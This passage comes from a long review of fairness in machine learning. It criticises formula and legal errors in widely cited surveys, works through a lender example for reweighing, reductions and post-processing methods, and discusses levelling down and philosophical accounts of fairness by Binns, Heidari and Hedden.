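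Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticise the alternatives. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a court tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. A lender can produce calibrated scores and still discriminate, by judging applicants on their neighbourhood's average repayment rate and ignoring individual facts that would show who is creditworthy. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike.

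Their argument is persuasive when the estimates are right, but a real lender does not know anyone's true chance of repaying. If past prejudice has distorted the records, a common cut-off applies the distortion to everyone in the group. Unequal error rates can also mean that a model predicts worse for one group, so they are worth measuring even if a developer should not force them to be equal. The conclusion also depends on the moral premise that people with equal risks should receive equal decisions, which statistics cannot establish. Caton and Haas cite the survey several times but do not set out this argument.

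### Mistakes in the formulas

Carey and Wu say existing surveys explain the mathematics well. This is a fair description of the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, who mostly quote their ten definitions from the original papers. Caton and Haas's preprint is less reliable.

Caton and Haas describe calibration in three different ways. In their opening summary, it means making false positive rates similar across groups, which is part of separation. Their later section on metrics defines it correctly, comparing outcomes among people with the same score. In the section on methods, it means that the share of positive predictions equals the share of people who have the outcome. The lender meets this last definition because its selection rate equals the base rate in both groups, but it fails the one in the opening summary.

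Two formulas in the same preprint are also wrong:

- Caton and Haas describe treatment equality as a ratio of false negatives to false positives, but their formula divides the false positive *rate* by the false negative *rate*. The lender's counts give a ratio of 1 in both groups, so it meets the definition. The formula gives 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so it seems to fail.
- Their formula for overall accuracy adds the true positive and true negative rates. The lender's "accuracy" is then 1.60 for group A and 1.75 for group B, although no model can be right more than 100 percent of the time. The correct figures are 80 and 92 percent.

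They also put conditional use accuracy equality, another name for sufficiency, in the family they match to separation. These mistakes are in the 2020 preprint, published four years before the journal version.

Alves and colleagues give the right formulas for all of these metrics, but their worked example wrongly reports ratios of false negatives to false positives of 2/5 for men and 2/7 for women. Their own table of applicants has two false negatives and one false positive for each sex, so the ratio is 2 for both and the model satisfies treatment equality. Elsewhere they write "predictive parity" when they mean predictive equality, the requirement of equal false positive rates.

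The problem persists in newer surveys. The February 2026 review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues prints the equal opportunity formula under the name "predictive parity", which would lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about COMPAS. The true gap in predictive values between Black and white defendants is about 4 percentage points, but the printed formula gives about 20.

Readers can catch some of these errors by comparing a formula with the surrounding text, which is usually right. But people consult a survey partly to avoid going back to the original papers, and a programmer who copies only the formula will miss the error.

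### How much law and philosophy the surveys contain

Mehrabi and colleagues do include some law. A table lists 11 attributes under two US statutes, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Both laws cover attributes such as race and religion, but only the housing law covers familial status and disability. The credit law's list includes "exercised rights under CCPA", but the survey does not spell out that CCPA is the Consumer Credit Protection Act. The survey takes the list from a technical paper by Jiahao Chen and others on measuring disparities.

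The 2019 version also describes six kinds of discrimination: direct, indirect, statistical, systemic, explainable and unexplainable. Systemic discrimination comes from an organization's policies or culture. Discrimination is "explainable" when some other attribute accounts for the difference between groups, and "unexplainable" when nothing justifies the difference.

According to Mehrabi and colleagues, explainable discrimination is "acceptable and legal". Their only source is a data-mining paper by Faisal Kamiran and Indrė Žliobaitė, who use census records in which men earn more than women on average and attribute the difference to women's shorter working hours. On their account, giving both sexes the same average income regardless of hours would be "reverse discrimination" against men.

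This misstates the law. Suppose that 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B work full-time, and that in both groups the lender approves 80 percent of full-time workers and 5 percent of everyone else. It then approves 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and working hours explain the whole gap. But under a disparate-impact test, a plaintiff can challenge the use of working hours itself, and the lender has to justify it. Duke Power lost *Griggs* because it could not justify its diploma rule.

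The revised version does not correct the claim. It classifies direct and indirect discrimination as the two forms of unexplainable discrimination, and treats systemic and statistical discrimination as sources of discrimination. It improves the account of COMPAS. In 2019 Mehrabi and colleagues wrote that the program gave Black offenders higher scores than white offenders "with the same profile", and the revision refers to false positive rates instead. It also directs readers who want legal theory to Romei and Ruggieri and to two works from 1974 and 1984. Neither version explains the steps of a discrimination case, and both use the terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" only as names for conditions an algorithm should meet.

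Mehrabi and colleagues say even less about philosophy. They observe that philosophers and psychologists tried to define fairness long before computer scientists did, and that no definition has won general agreement. They mention Reuben Binns's paper on political philosophy in one sentence. Their closest approach to philosophical discussion is a short paragraph on future research, which distinguishes equality (giving everyone the same) from equity (giving people what they need to succeed). They do not explain any moral theory.

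Caton and Haas pay more attention to the law than their stated focus on technical approaches suggests. They begin with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and trace the ratio of selection rates to legal rules on hiring. They also warn several times that a method may be unlawful. They cite Barocas and Selbst when they warn about altering training data, and the EU's data protection law when they warn about models that are hard to explain. But a developer could not act on most of these warnings, because Caton and Haas rarely say which law applies or what it forbids. In their section on thresholding, they discuss separate cut-off scores for protected groups without mentioning that the United States banned them for employment tests in 1991.

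Caton and Haas acknowledge the philosophical gap but do little to fill it. They report the criticism that mathematical definitions "often do not map to normative social, economic, or legal understandings" of fairness, and they return to the problem in two of their four dilemmas. They do not describe those understandings, so a reader learns that a metric may be inadequate but not how to judge whether it is.

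Carey and Wu are therefore largely right to charge both surveys with omission. Caton and Haas tell readers that something is missing, so a careful reader would look for it elsewhere. The legal claim in Mehrabi and colleagues' survey is more dangerous, because a developer could take it as permission to stop investigating once some attribute explains a gap.

### General surveys of 2025 and 2026

Recent general surveys mostly follow the same plan. *Fairness in machine learning: A Compact Survey* (De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, 2026) summarizes sources of bias, then independence, separation and sufficiency, then the three stages of intervention. Benítez-Peña and colleagues begin with the legal idea of a less discriminatory alternative and attribute the conflict between group and individual fairness to "deeper normative tensions". They then turn to algorithms without explaining how a court would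 compare two models or what the normative positions are.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) classified 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*. They note, in almost the same words as Caton and Haas five years earlier, that mathematical definitions often miss the normative and legal meanings of fairness. Authors now seem to acknowledge this limitation routinely before they discuss metrics.

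Their method helps explain why this material is still missing. They searched a large research database for papers about software and fairness, and restricted the search to computer science. A search like that leaves out law review articles, such as Barocas and Selbst's, however relevant they are. A systematic search makes a survey's coverage easier to check, but it can also exclude work from other disciplines before anyone reads it.

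Surveys outside the standard format show some signs of change. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites legal work on the right not to be subject to automated decisions, as well as critics who want researchers to study power and not only bias, though a citation alone does not explain the work. Weinberg's earlier *Rethinking Fairness* surveys criticisms of technical fairness methods from philosophy, legal studies, anthropology and other fields, grouped into nine themes. Reading it alongside a technical survey fills much of the gap, but a newcomer who starts with Mehrabi and colleagues or Caton and Haas has to know to look for it.

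## How the surveyed algorithms work and how they performed in later tests

Caton and Haas sorted the methods for reducing unfairness into 11 areas but declined to rank them. Later researchers compared many of these methods and found that one of the oldest and simplest performed as well as or better than the others. The earlier lender example can illustrate how one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing method work.

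Suppose the lender's model sorts applicants into two classes, strong and weak.

| | Strong applicants | Weak applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50, of whom 40 would repay | 50, of whom 10 would repay |
| Group B | 20, of whom 16 would repay | 80, of whom 4 would repay |

The lender approves the strong applicants and refuses the weak ones. It therefore approves 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, as before, and makes 28 mistakes in 200 decisions.

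### Reweighing the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders's reweighing gives every training record a weight. During training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 2 costs the model twice as much as a mistake on a record with a weight of 1. If S is a person's group and Y the outcome, the weight is:

P(S) × P(Y) ÷ P(S, Y)

The product P(S) × P(Y) is the share of records that would have both this group and this outcome if the two were unrelated, and P(S, Y) is the actual share. In the example, each group makes up half of the records, and 35 percent of all applicants repay.

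| Records | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 50 | 0.5 × 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 0.7 | 35 |
| Group A, defaulted | 50 | 0.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.25 = 1.3 | 65 |
| Group B, repaid | 20 | 0.5 × 0.35 ÷ 0.10 = 1.75 | 35 |
| Group B, defaulted | 80 | 0.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.40 = 0.8125 | 65 |

Both groups now have weighted counts of 35 and 65, so group membership alone no longer predicts repayment.

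Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal selection rates, though. Suppose the model sees only whether an applicant is strong or weak. In the weighted data, 78 percent of strong applicants and 11 percent of weak ones repay, compared with 80 and 11 percent before weighting. The model still approves the strong and refuses the weak, so the selection rates stay at 50 and 20 percent. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that reweighing often left a substantial disparity on real data too.

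A developer who uses these weights has decided that the model should not learn the gap in repayment. This may be reasonable if the gap comes from biased records, for example because the lender chased late payments harder in group B. If the gap is real, the weights make group B look safer than it is. Testing the model on more of the lender's records cannot show which is true, because they contain the same gap.

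### Training as a game

Agarwal and colleagues build the fairness metric into training by setting up a game between a learner, which trains models, and another part of the program, which sets penalties for violating the metric.

1. The learner trains a model that makes as few mistakes as possible.
2. The penalty-setter measures how far the model violates the metric and adjusts the penalties.
3. The penalties change the cost of each decision. If the model approves too many people in group A, approving anyone in group A becomes more expensive and approving anyone in group B becomes cheaper.
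4. The learner trains a new model with these costs. The cycle repeats until neither side could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

The result is a collection of models, and the program picks one at random for each decision.

Suppose the lender wants demographic parity and the model can use an applicant's group. Every mistake costs 1, and δ is the current penalty on group A. Approving someone in group A whose probability of repaying is q has an expected cost of 1 − q + δ, and refusing that person has an expected cost of q. In group B the penalty has the opposite sign. The learner picks the cheaper decision, so it approves an applicant when:

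- in group A, q > (1 + δ)/2
- in group B, q > (1 − δ)/2

Without a penalty, the cut-off is 50 percent for everyone. When δ reaches 0.6, the cut-off is 80 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The strong applicants in group A have exactly an 80 percent chance of repaying, so the learner approves all 50 if the penalty is slightly lower and none if it is slightly higher. The game settles on a mixture that gives each of them a 40 percent chance of a loan. The lender then approves 20 people in each group on average, and its expected mistakes rise from 28 to 46.

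The lender could also reach parity by approving 30 weak applicants in group B, but it would then make 55 mistakes. The method searches for the most accurate way to satisfy the metric, so it removes 30 loans from group A and adds none in group B.

The method works with any standard learning algorithm that accepts different costs for different records. It needs the protected attribute during training but not when the lender makes decisions. It cannot enforce predictive parity or calibration, because those metrics are calculated only among people who received a particular prediction, and the predictions change during training.

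Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four data sets, training on 75 percent of each and testing on the rest. It generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and post-processing. Post-processing removed the disparity but sometimes made more mistakes than their method did at a similar level of disparity.

The developer has to choose the inputs to the game, including the metric, the gap to tolerate and the weight given to each kind of mistake. The calculation above treats lending to a defaulter and refusing someone who would repay as equally bad, which a refused applicant might dispute. The lottery also needs a justification, because a strong applicant in group A has a 40 percent chance of a loan, while an equally strong applicant in group B is certain to get one. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that produces a single model without a lottery, but it sacrifices some accuracy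 or fairness.

### Separate cut-offs and lotteries

Hardt and colleagues change how the lender uses a trained model's scores without changing the model itself. For equal opportunity, the lender calculates the true positive rate at every possible cut-off in each group, then picks one cut-off per group so that the rates match. Many pairs meet this condition, so the lender chooses the one that costs it least.

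Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both true positive and false positive rates must match across groups, and a single cut-off per group can rarely equalize both. Hardt and colleagues therefore use two cut-offs in a group where necessary. The lender approves everyone above the higher cut-off, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides by lottery for those in between.

The lender in the example already satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 80 percent in both groups, but its false positive rate is 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 5 percent would also cut its true positive rate to 20 percent. The solution with the fewest mistakes raises group B's false positive rate to 20 percent. Because the model has only two classes, the lottery covers everyone in group B, giving applicants the model classes as strong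 a 96 percent chance of a loan and those it classes as weak a 16 percent chance.

On average, the lender now approves 32 people in group B, of whom 16 repay. The 12 extra loans add 12 defaults and no repayments. The share of correct decisions in group B falls from 92 to 80 percent, and nothing changes in group A.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender that makes a profit on applicants with at least an 82 percent chance of avoiding default. The table compares the lender's profit under each rule with the most it could earn by choosing each group's cut-off freely.

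| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would not default, the most profitable rule in the table made it significantly harder for Black applicants to qualify than for others. Equalized odds removed that difference but led to more cautious lending, which made it slightly harder for such applicants in every group to get a loan.

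These profits do not settle whether a lender may treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Another objection is that the lottery can give people with nearly identical scores very different chances of a loan, as Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) show in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*. Hardt and colleagues recommend the adjustment only when a lender cannot get better data or inputs, and they warn against treating a satisfied metric as proof of fairness.

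### Eleven thousand models compared

Most research on bias mitigation has focused on changing the training procedure, which is called in-processing. Max Hort and colleagues reviewed 341 studies and, according to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, counted 212 on in-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some overlap.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether the more complicated methods improve on post-processing. They identified two errors in earlier comparisons. First, researchers had usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, and exact equality reduces accuracy more. Second, they had compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could perform better because its model was already better.

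Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing" to correct the second error. They take a model trained to be fair, keep its scores, and choose the cut-offs for each group that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then post-process the model with the best scores to every level of disparity, from none to the level it has without any constraint.

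They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, including the game described above. Counting the standard models on their own, this gave 20 algorithms. They trained each one with 50 different settings, so each experiment produced 1,000 models, and the eleven experiments on six data sets produced 11,000. The five main data sets came from a 2018 US census survey and had between 600,000 and 2.3 million records each. The main experiments compared four racial groups.

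In every experiment, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error, at every level of disparity. On three of the five census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the best scores, so these methods can help produce good scores, perhaps because some use far more computing time. The game-based method, for example, took about ten times as long to train as the standard model underneath it.

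The result agrees with a theorem Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016, that post-processing a nearly optimal score gives a nearly optimal solution under equalized odds. Hardt has an interest in the outcome as an inventor of post-processing, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results. They tested only tabular data, not images or text, and only one fairness criterion, equal error rates. They say their work adds nothing to the debate over whether error rates should be equal.

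US employers may be unable to use the best-performing method because a 1991 law bans separate cut-off scores by race on employment tests. They might have to accept a less accurate method that does not use race when making decisions.

### Fragile tests and poor data

Small changes to an experiment can reverse the ranking of fairness methods. In 2019, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues compared several methods and found that the results shifted when they split the same data differently into training and test sets. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, add that researchers use so many combinations of data, models and metrics that the methods' results are hard to compare. They warn that a company could cite a fragile result to justify a discriminatory system.

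Much of the evidence also comes from a few old data sets. Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided two of the most popular:

- The COMPAS data have severe problems in how people collected them. They include biased measurements and label leakage, which means that information about the outcome has slipped into the inputs. ProPublica's overstated reoffending rate, described earlier, is a further problem.
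- The German credit data contain only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and an encoding problem makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. This casts doubt on findings about women in those records, such as the rule about older used-car buyers that the data miners reported in 2010.

The Adult data set has about 49,000 US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is useless, but it is right more than 75 percent of the time and satisfies demographic parity perfectly. In 2021, Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and others proposed retiring the data set because its peculiarities, including the $50,000 cut-off, limit what researchers can conclude from it. They built the larger census data sets that Cruz and Hardt later used.

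Newer work still relies on all three. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refines reweighing by estimating how each training record affects each group and giving less weight to records that widen the gap. The paper measures four kinds of disparity on seven data sets, including COMPAS, German credit and Adult. One version of the method reduced the disparity by more than half in 17 of the 28 cases, and the other did so in 19.

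These results are weak evidence of how the method would rank overall. Yang and colleagues tested their own method and compared it only with other pre-processing methods, leaving out the post-processing that had performed best two years earlier. They also define equality of opportunity by false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues use true positive rates. For the lender, the gap would be 15 percentage points under the first definition and zero under the second.

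### Levelling down

The lender's attempts at parity show a problem that *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls levelling down, which means closing a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other. Under demographic parity, the lender made 30 fewer loans to group A and no more to group B. Under equalized odds, it made worse predictions for group B without improving those for group A.

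Their main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, flagging more would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This equalizes the true positive rates, but more white patients' cancers go undetected and no Black patient benefits.

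Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why programs tend to do this. A metric like demographic parity requires equal rates but does not set their level, so developers choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction was uncertain, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to approve borderline people in one group and refuse borderline people in the other.

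They ran the introductory example from Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit on the Adult data, with a slightly more flexible model. For each of the three metrics they tried, the program raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's. A test with IBM's toolkit gave a similar result, although they identify the data as German credit in the text and as Adult in the figure caption. They concede that these tests alone do not show whether the reductions were avoidable. Standard fairness reports don't show such reductions, because they give only the difference between the groups' rates.

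The strongest evidence that a fairness penalty can leave everyone worse off comes from image recognition. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates between men and women. The gap narrowed, but performance fell for every group, including the one that started worst off.

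Zietlow and colleagues trace this to the size of the models. A large neural network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its error rates on them are near zero for every group and the penalty has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs. The gap can still shrink if training goes worse, because a model that guesses at random also has equal error rates across groups. They found that one approach, generating additional training images for whichever group the model served worst, improved results for the disadvantaged group.

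A loss to one group is not always levelling down. If a lender has money for only 70 loans, it cannot give group B more without giving group A fewer. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses caused by scarcity from those caused only by how a program enforces a metric.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a good purpose. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer might withhold an accurate model for one group to force a company to improve it for the others. They argue that levelling down needs an explicit reason, which is missing when programs do it by default.

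### Constraints that level up

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain level, such as a true positive rate of 70 percent. Lowering one group's rate does not help satisfy this kind of constraint, so there is no reason to lower it unless another group benefits.

On the Adult data, raising the rate of positive predictions for women to the men's level without changing the men's rate reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A partial version raised the women's rate only as far as ordinary parity had, again without lowering the men's. These results are from training data, so they illustrate the mechanism but not how well it would work on new cases.

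Developers can apply the idea with existing software. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can set a minimum true positive rate, selection rate or precision for every group, and can also combine a standard metric with a rule that forces levelling up. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal benefits for both groups, but with each group's position without any fairness rule as a baseline, so that the better-off group cannot lose.

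If a fairness metric only compares the share of each group above some minimum standard, a program can satisfy it by pushing people in every group below that standard, so the metric does not guarantee the minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out this risk in metrics that borrow the idea of a minimum from moral philosophy and then equalize it across groups.

Levelling up can also do harm. If the lender in the example had to approve at least half of each group, nearly all of the extra borrowers in group B would default. A minimum true positive rate of 80 percent would change nothing, because both groups already reach it. Levelling up suits cancer screening better than lending, because a false alarm in screening usually leads only to an extra scan.

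### Choices that accuracy cannot settle

A developer who has picked a method must still decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. According to Waller and colleagues, researchers report the loss but usually do not discuss whether it is acceptable. An increase from 28 mistakes to 46 might be tolerable for a bank making small loans. In cancer screening, whether it was acceptable would depend on how many of the extra mistakes were missed cancers.

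Most methods also require data on each person's protected attribute, at least during training. Waller and colleagues note that UK and EU data protection law requires a justification for collecting this data, and that many organizations do not hold it. Except in special cases, changing someone's result because of a protected attribute may itself be unlawful discrimination under the UK Equality Act. A person who asks why the lender refused a loan may need an explanation of both the adjustment and the original model.

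Developers should still check any legal guidance they take from such papers. Waller and colleagues write that US law defines a system as unfair if its disparate impact is less than 80 percent. Watkins and colleagues had found the same mistake about the four-fifths rule in fairness software a year earlier.

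## From 2018: the definitions tested against moral and political philosophy

Mehrabi and colleagues gave one sentence of their survey to *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2018), in which Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, reviewed what philosophers say about discrimination and equality. Binns listed questions that a metric cannot answer. Which facts about a person are legitimate grounds for treating them differently? Does past injustice matter? Should a lender give everyone the same chance of a loan, or do the most it can for the people who are worst off? Should it consider only the harm its own refusals do, or also what applicants suffer elsewhere?

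Binns found that common accounts of why discrimination is wrong fit algorithms badly. Some philosophers say it is wrong because the decision-maker feels contempt or hostility. A model has no attitudes, although its developers and the people whose past decisions it learned from may. Others say discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, as when an employer rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average. That objection would apply to every predictive model, since two people with the same recorded attributes get the same score. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer replied that everyone generalizes. An employer who uses an aptitude test instead of asking about smoking is still generalizing from test scores to work, and some people who fail the test would have done the job well. In his view, people who object to a generalization are usually objecting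 that it is too crude.

Binns concluded that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for several ideas about equality. Some philosophers think people should have equal welfare, while others favor equal resources or an equal capability to do certain things. What should be equal may also vary by setting. For example, most people accept a test for a job but not for the right to vote. Binns suggests that airport security may call for equal search rates across groups even if base rates differ, because singling out one group damages social solidarity.

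### Equality of opportunity

Computer scientists have most often used theories of equality of opportunity, the ideal that people should compete for desirable positions on fair terms. The ideal is much broader than the metric that Hardt and colleagues named after it. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions of the ideal.

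Formal equality of opportunity requires employers to open jobs to everyone and judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. It does not cover how people got those qualifications, so an employer who demands a degree from every applicant satisfies it even if universities turn women away. Heidari and colleagues equate formal equality of opportunity with deleting the protected attribute from the data. Deleting the attribute does not seem to be enough, because the model can still rely on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of an applicant's car.

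Rawls argued for a stronger form of equality of opportunity, in which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. A society therefore has to give children fair access to education as well as ban biased hiring.

Luck egalitarians object that talent is also a matter of luck. They accept inequalities that result from people's choices and want to correct those that result from circumstances nobody chose. Binns points out that this gives a reason, independent of race, to object to COMPAS, since the program used facts such as crime in a defendant's family and neighbourhood. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has criticized the theory for its treatment of carers. Someone who gives up paid work to look after a relative has made a choice, so a strict luck egalitarian would offer no compensation for the lost income.

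The economist John Roemer made luck egalitarianism measurable by comparing each person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances. Suppose two women and two men apply for a job. Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. Under the Rawlsian version, as Heidari and colleagues formalize it, Alice and Bob should have equal prospects because both have five years of education. Under Roemer's, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben because each has the most education among applicants of their own sex.

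In the formulas, F is the distribution of benefits that a policy produces, c and c′ are any two circumstances (such as being a man or a woman), e is a level of effort and π is a person's rank for effort within their own group:

- Rawlsian: F(benefit given c, e) = F(benefit given c′, e)
- Luck-egalitarian: F(benefit given c, π) = F(benefit given c′, π)

"Effort" here covers everything for which society holds people responsible, which in the Rawlsian formula includes talent.

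### From moral assumptions to metrics

Heidari and colleagues turned these conditions into fairness metrics by treating the model as the policy and group membership as the circumstance. They define a person's advantage as

u = a − d

where a is the benefit the person actually gets and d is the benefit the person deserves, given what they are responsible for. A model is fair if people who are equally deserving have the same chances of each level of u in every group. Different choices of a and d then produce different metrics.

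| Metric | What a person deserves (d) | What a person gets (a) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision, Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome, Y | The decision, Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 if the decision is wrong, 0 if it is right | Rawlsian |
| Sufficiency | The prediction, Ŷ | The true outcome, Y | Luck-egalitarian |

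The lender from the earlier example illustrates the second row. An applicant who would repay deserves a loan, so d is 1. Approval gives this applicant an advantage of 0, and refusal gives −1. The lender refuses 20 percent of these applicants in both groups. An applicant who would default has a d of 0, so approval gives an undeserved advantage of 1. The lender approves 20 percent of these applicants in group A but 5 percent in group B. It fails because these approval rates differ, and it could pass only if the refusal and approval rates were both equal across the groups, as equalized odds requires.

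This derivation assumes that people are responsible for the recorded outcome, but Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have shaped it. If discrimination by employers causes some of the defaults in group B, repayment depends partly on circumstance, and equalized odds no longer follows from the Rawlsian condition.

Sufficiency assumes that people are responsible for their predicted risk and that they benefit from the true outcome. Drink-driving law fits the first assumption, because it punishes equally dangerous drivers alike even though only a few of them crash. To illustrate both assumptions, Heidari and colleagues imagine an online course that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an exam. The students control how they study, and they benefit from passing rather than from the prediction. Lending does not fit the second assumption, because applicants who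 would have repaid a loan gain nothing from that if the lender refuses them.

The proof for sufficiency also simplifies rank, treating "approved" and "refused" as the only two ranks in each group. In Roemer's theory, rank is a percentile. If a lender approves half of group A and a fifth of group B, an applicant who ranks above 60 percent of their group gets a loan in group A but not in group B. With percentile ranks, the luck-egalitarian condition would therefore compare approved people in one group with refused people in the other, and it would not yield sufficiency.

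Heidari and colleagues use the mapping to reinterpret the proofs that fairness metrics conflict. Equalized odds and sufficiency rest on different views of what people are responsible for, and usually at most one of those views is right in a given setting, so nobody needs to satisfy both metrics. This helps only if people can agree on which view is right. In the COMPAS dispute, they would have to decide whether a defendant should be held responsible for a predicted risk or only for his or her later actions.

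### When demographic parity is justified

The top row of the table assumes that everyone is equally deserving. In lending, this means that someone who would default deserves a loan as much as someone who would repay, which few people would accept.

Even where equal desert is plausible, it does not by itself lead to demographic parity. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the derivation with an invasive medical examination that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. All patients equally deserve the right care. But if 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of another have the disease, a doctor who examines exactly those patients gives everyone what they deserve while examining the two groups at different rates. The example also violates the derivation's other assumption, that the decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it. Given these benefits and harms, the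 Rawlsian condition requires equal accuracy across groups instead of equal examination rates.

Another argument for demographic parity appeals to injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish two ways in which groups born with equal potential can end up with different records. Measurement bias occurs when the records misstate people's abilities, as when lenders forgave late payments by men but not by women. "Life's bias" occurs when social conditions change the abilities themselves, as when more women raise children alone and so find it harder to repay loans. A natural rule would require equal selection rates if, and only if, groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias has created the gap.

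Applying the rule already requires a theory of justice. For example, some parents read bedtime stories to their children, which may raise the children's test scores. Some philosophers think the resulting inequality is never unjust, but luck egalitarians disagree because children don't choose their parents.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule using two invented cases. In the first, discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but gives the child monthly migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows which babies need it. Injustice caused the gap in treatment rates between the groups, but nobody has a reason to prefer equal rates, which would leave some sick babies untreated or give healthy ones migraines for no benefit.

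The second case concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. A drone saves more lives in the crowded city, where one group mostly lives, than in the suburbs, where the other does. A program that maximizes lives saved might give city residents ten times the chance of rescue. No injustice caused people to live where they do, but everyone equally deserves rescue, so Hertweck and colleagues think the program should move towards equal chances, even at some cost in lives. They admit this case is less conclusive than the first, and a utilitarian would reject it.

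The cases differ in whether everyone wants what the program hands out. Rescue is good for anyone in a flood, but the treatment harms people who do not need it. A loan is more like the treatment, because it can ruin someone who cannot repay it. An unjust gap in repayment is therefore a weak reason for equal approval rates, though it may be a strong reason to help group B in some other way.

### Hedden's coins

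The philosopher Brian Hedden questioned whether fairness requires any of these metrics. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he tested 11 of them on a predictor he considers indisputably fair.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label with its true probability of landing heads. Each person then goes to room A or room B, also at random. A predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts that their coin will land heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

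Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
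| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

All ten measures differ between the rooms because the coins in room B are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. Only the eleventh criterion, calibration within groups, holds, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands heads three times in four in either room. The proofs that metrics conflict cannot explain the ten failures, since those conflicts require unequal base rates and the rooms' base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel had made a related objection to equal error rates, but with groups whose average risks differed.

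Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for a fair prediction. A single counterexample, however unrealistic, is enough to show this. He allows that a gap in one of these metrics may still be evidence that something is wrong. He also distinguishes a fair predictor from a just use of it. A city worried about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their taxes, and a court could similarly keep an accurate risk score but change how judges act on it. Where no such remedy is politically possible, he accepts that there may be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

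### Replies to Hedden

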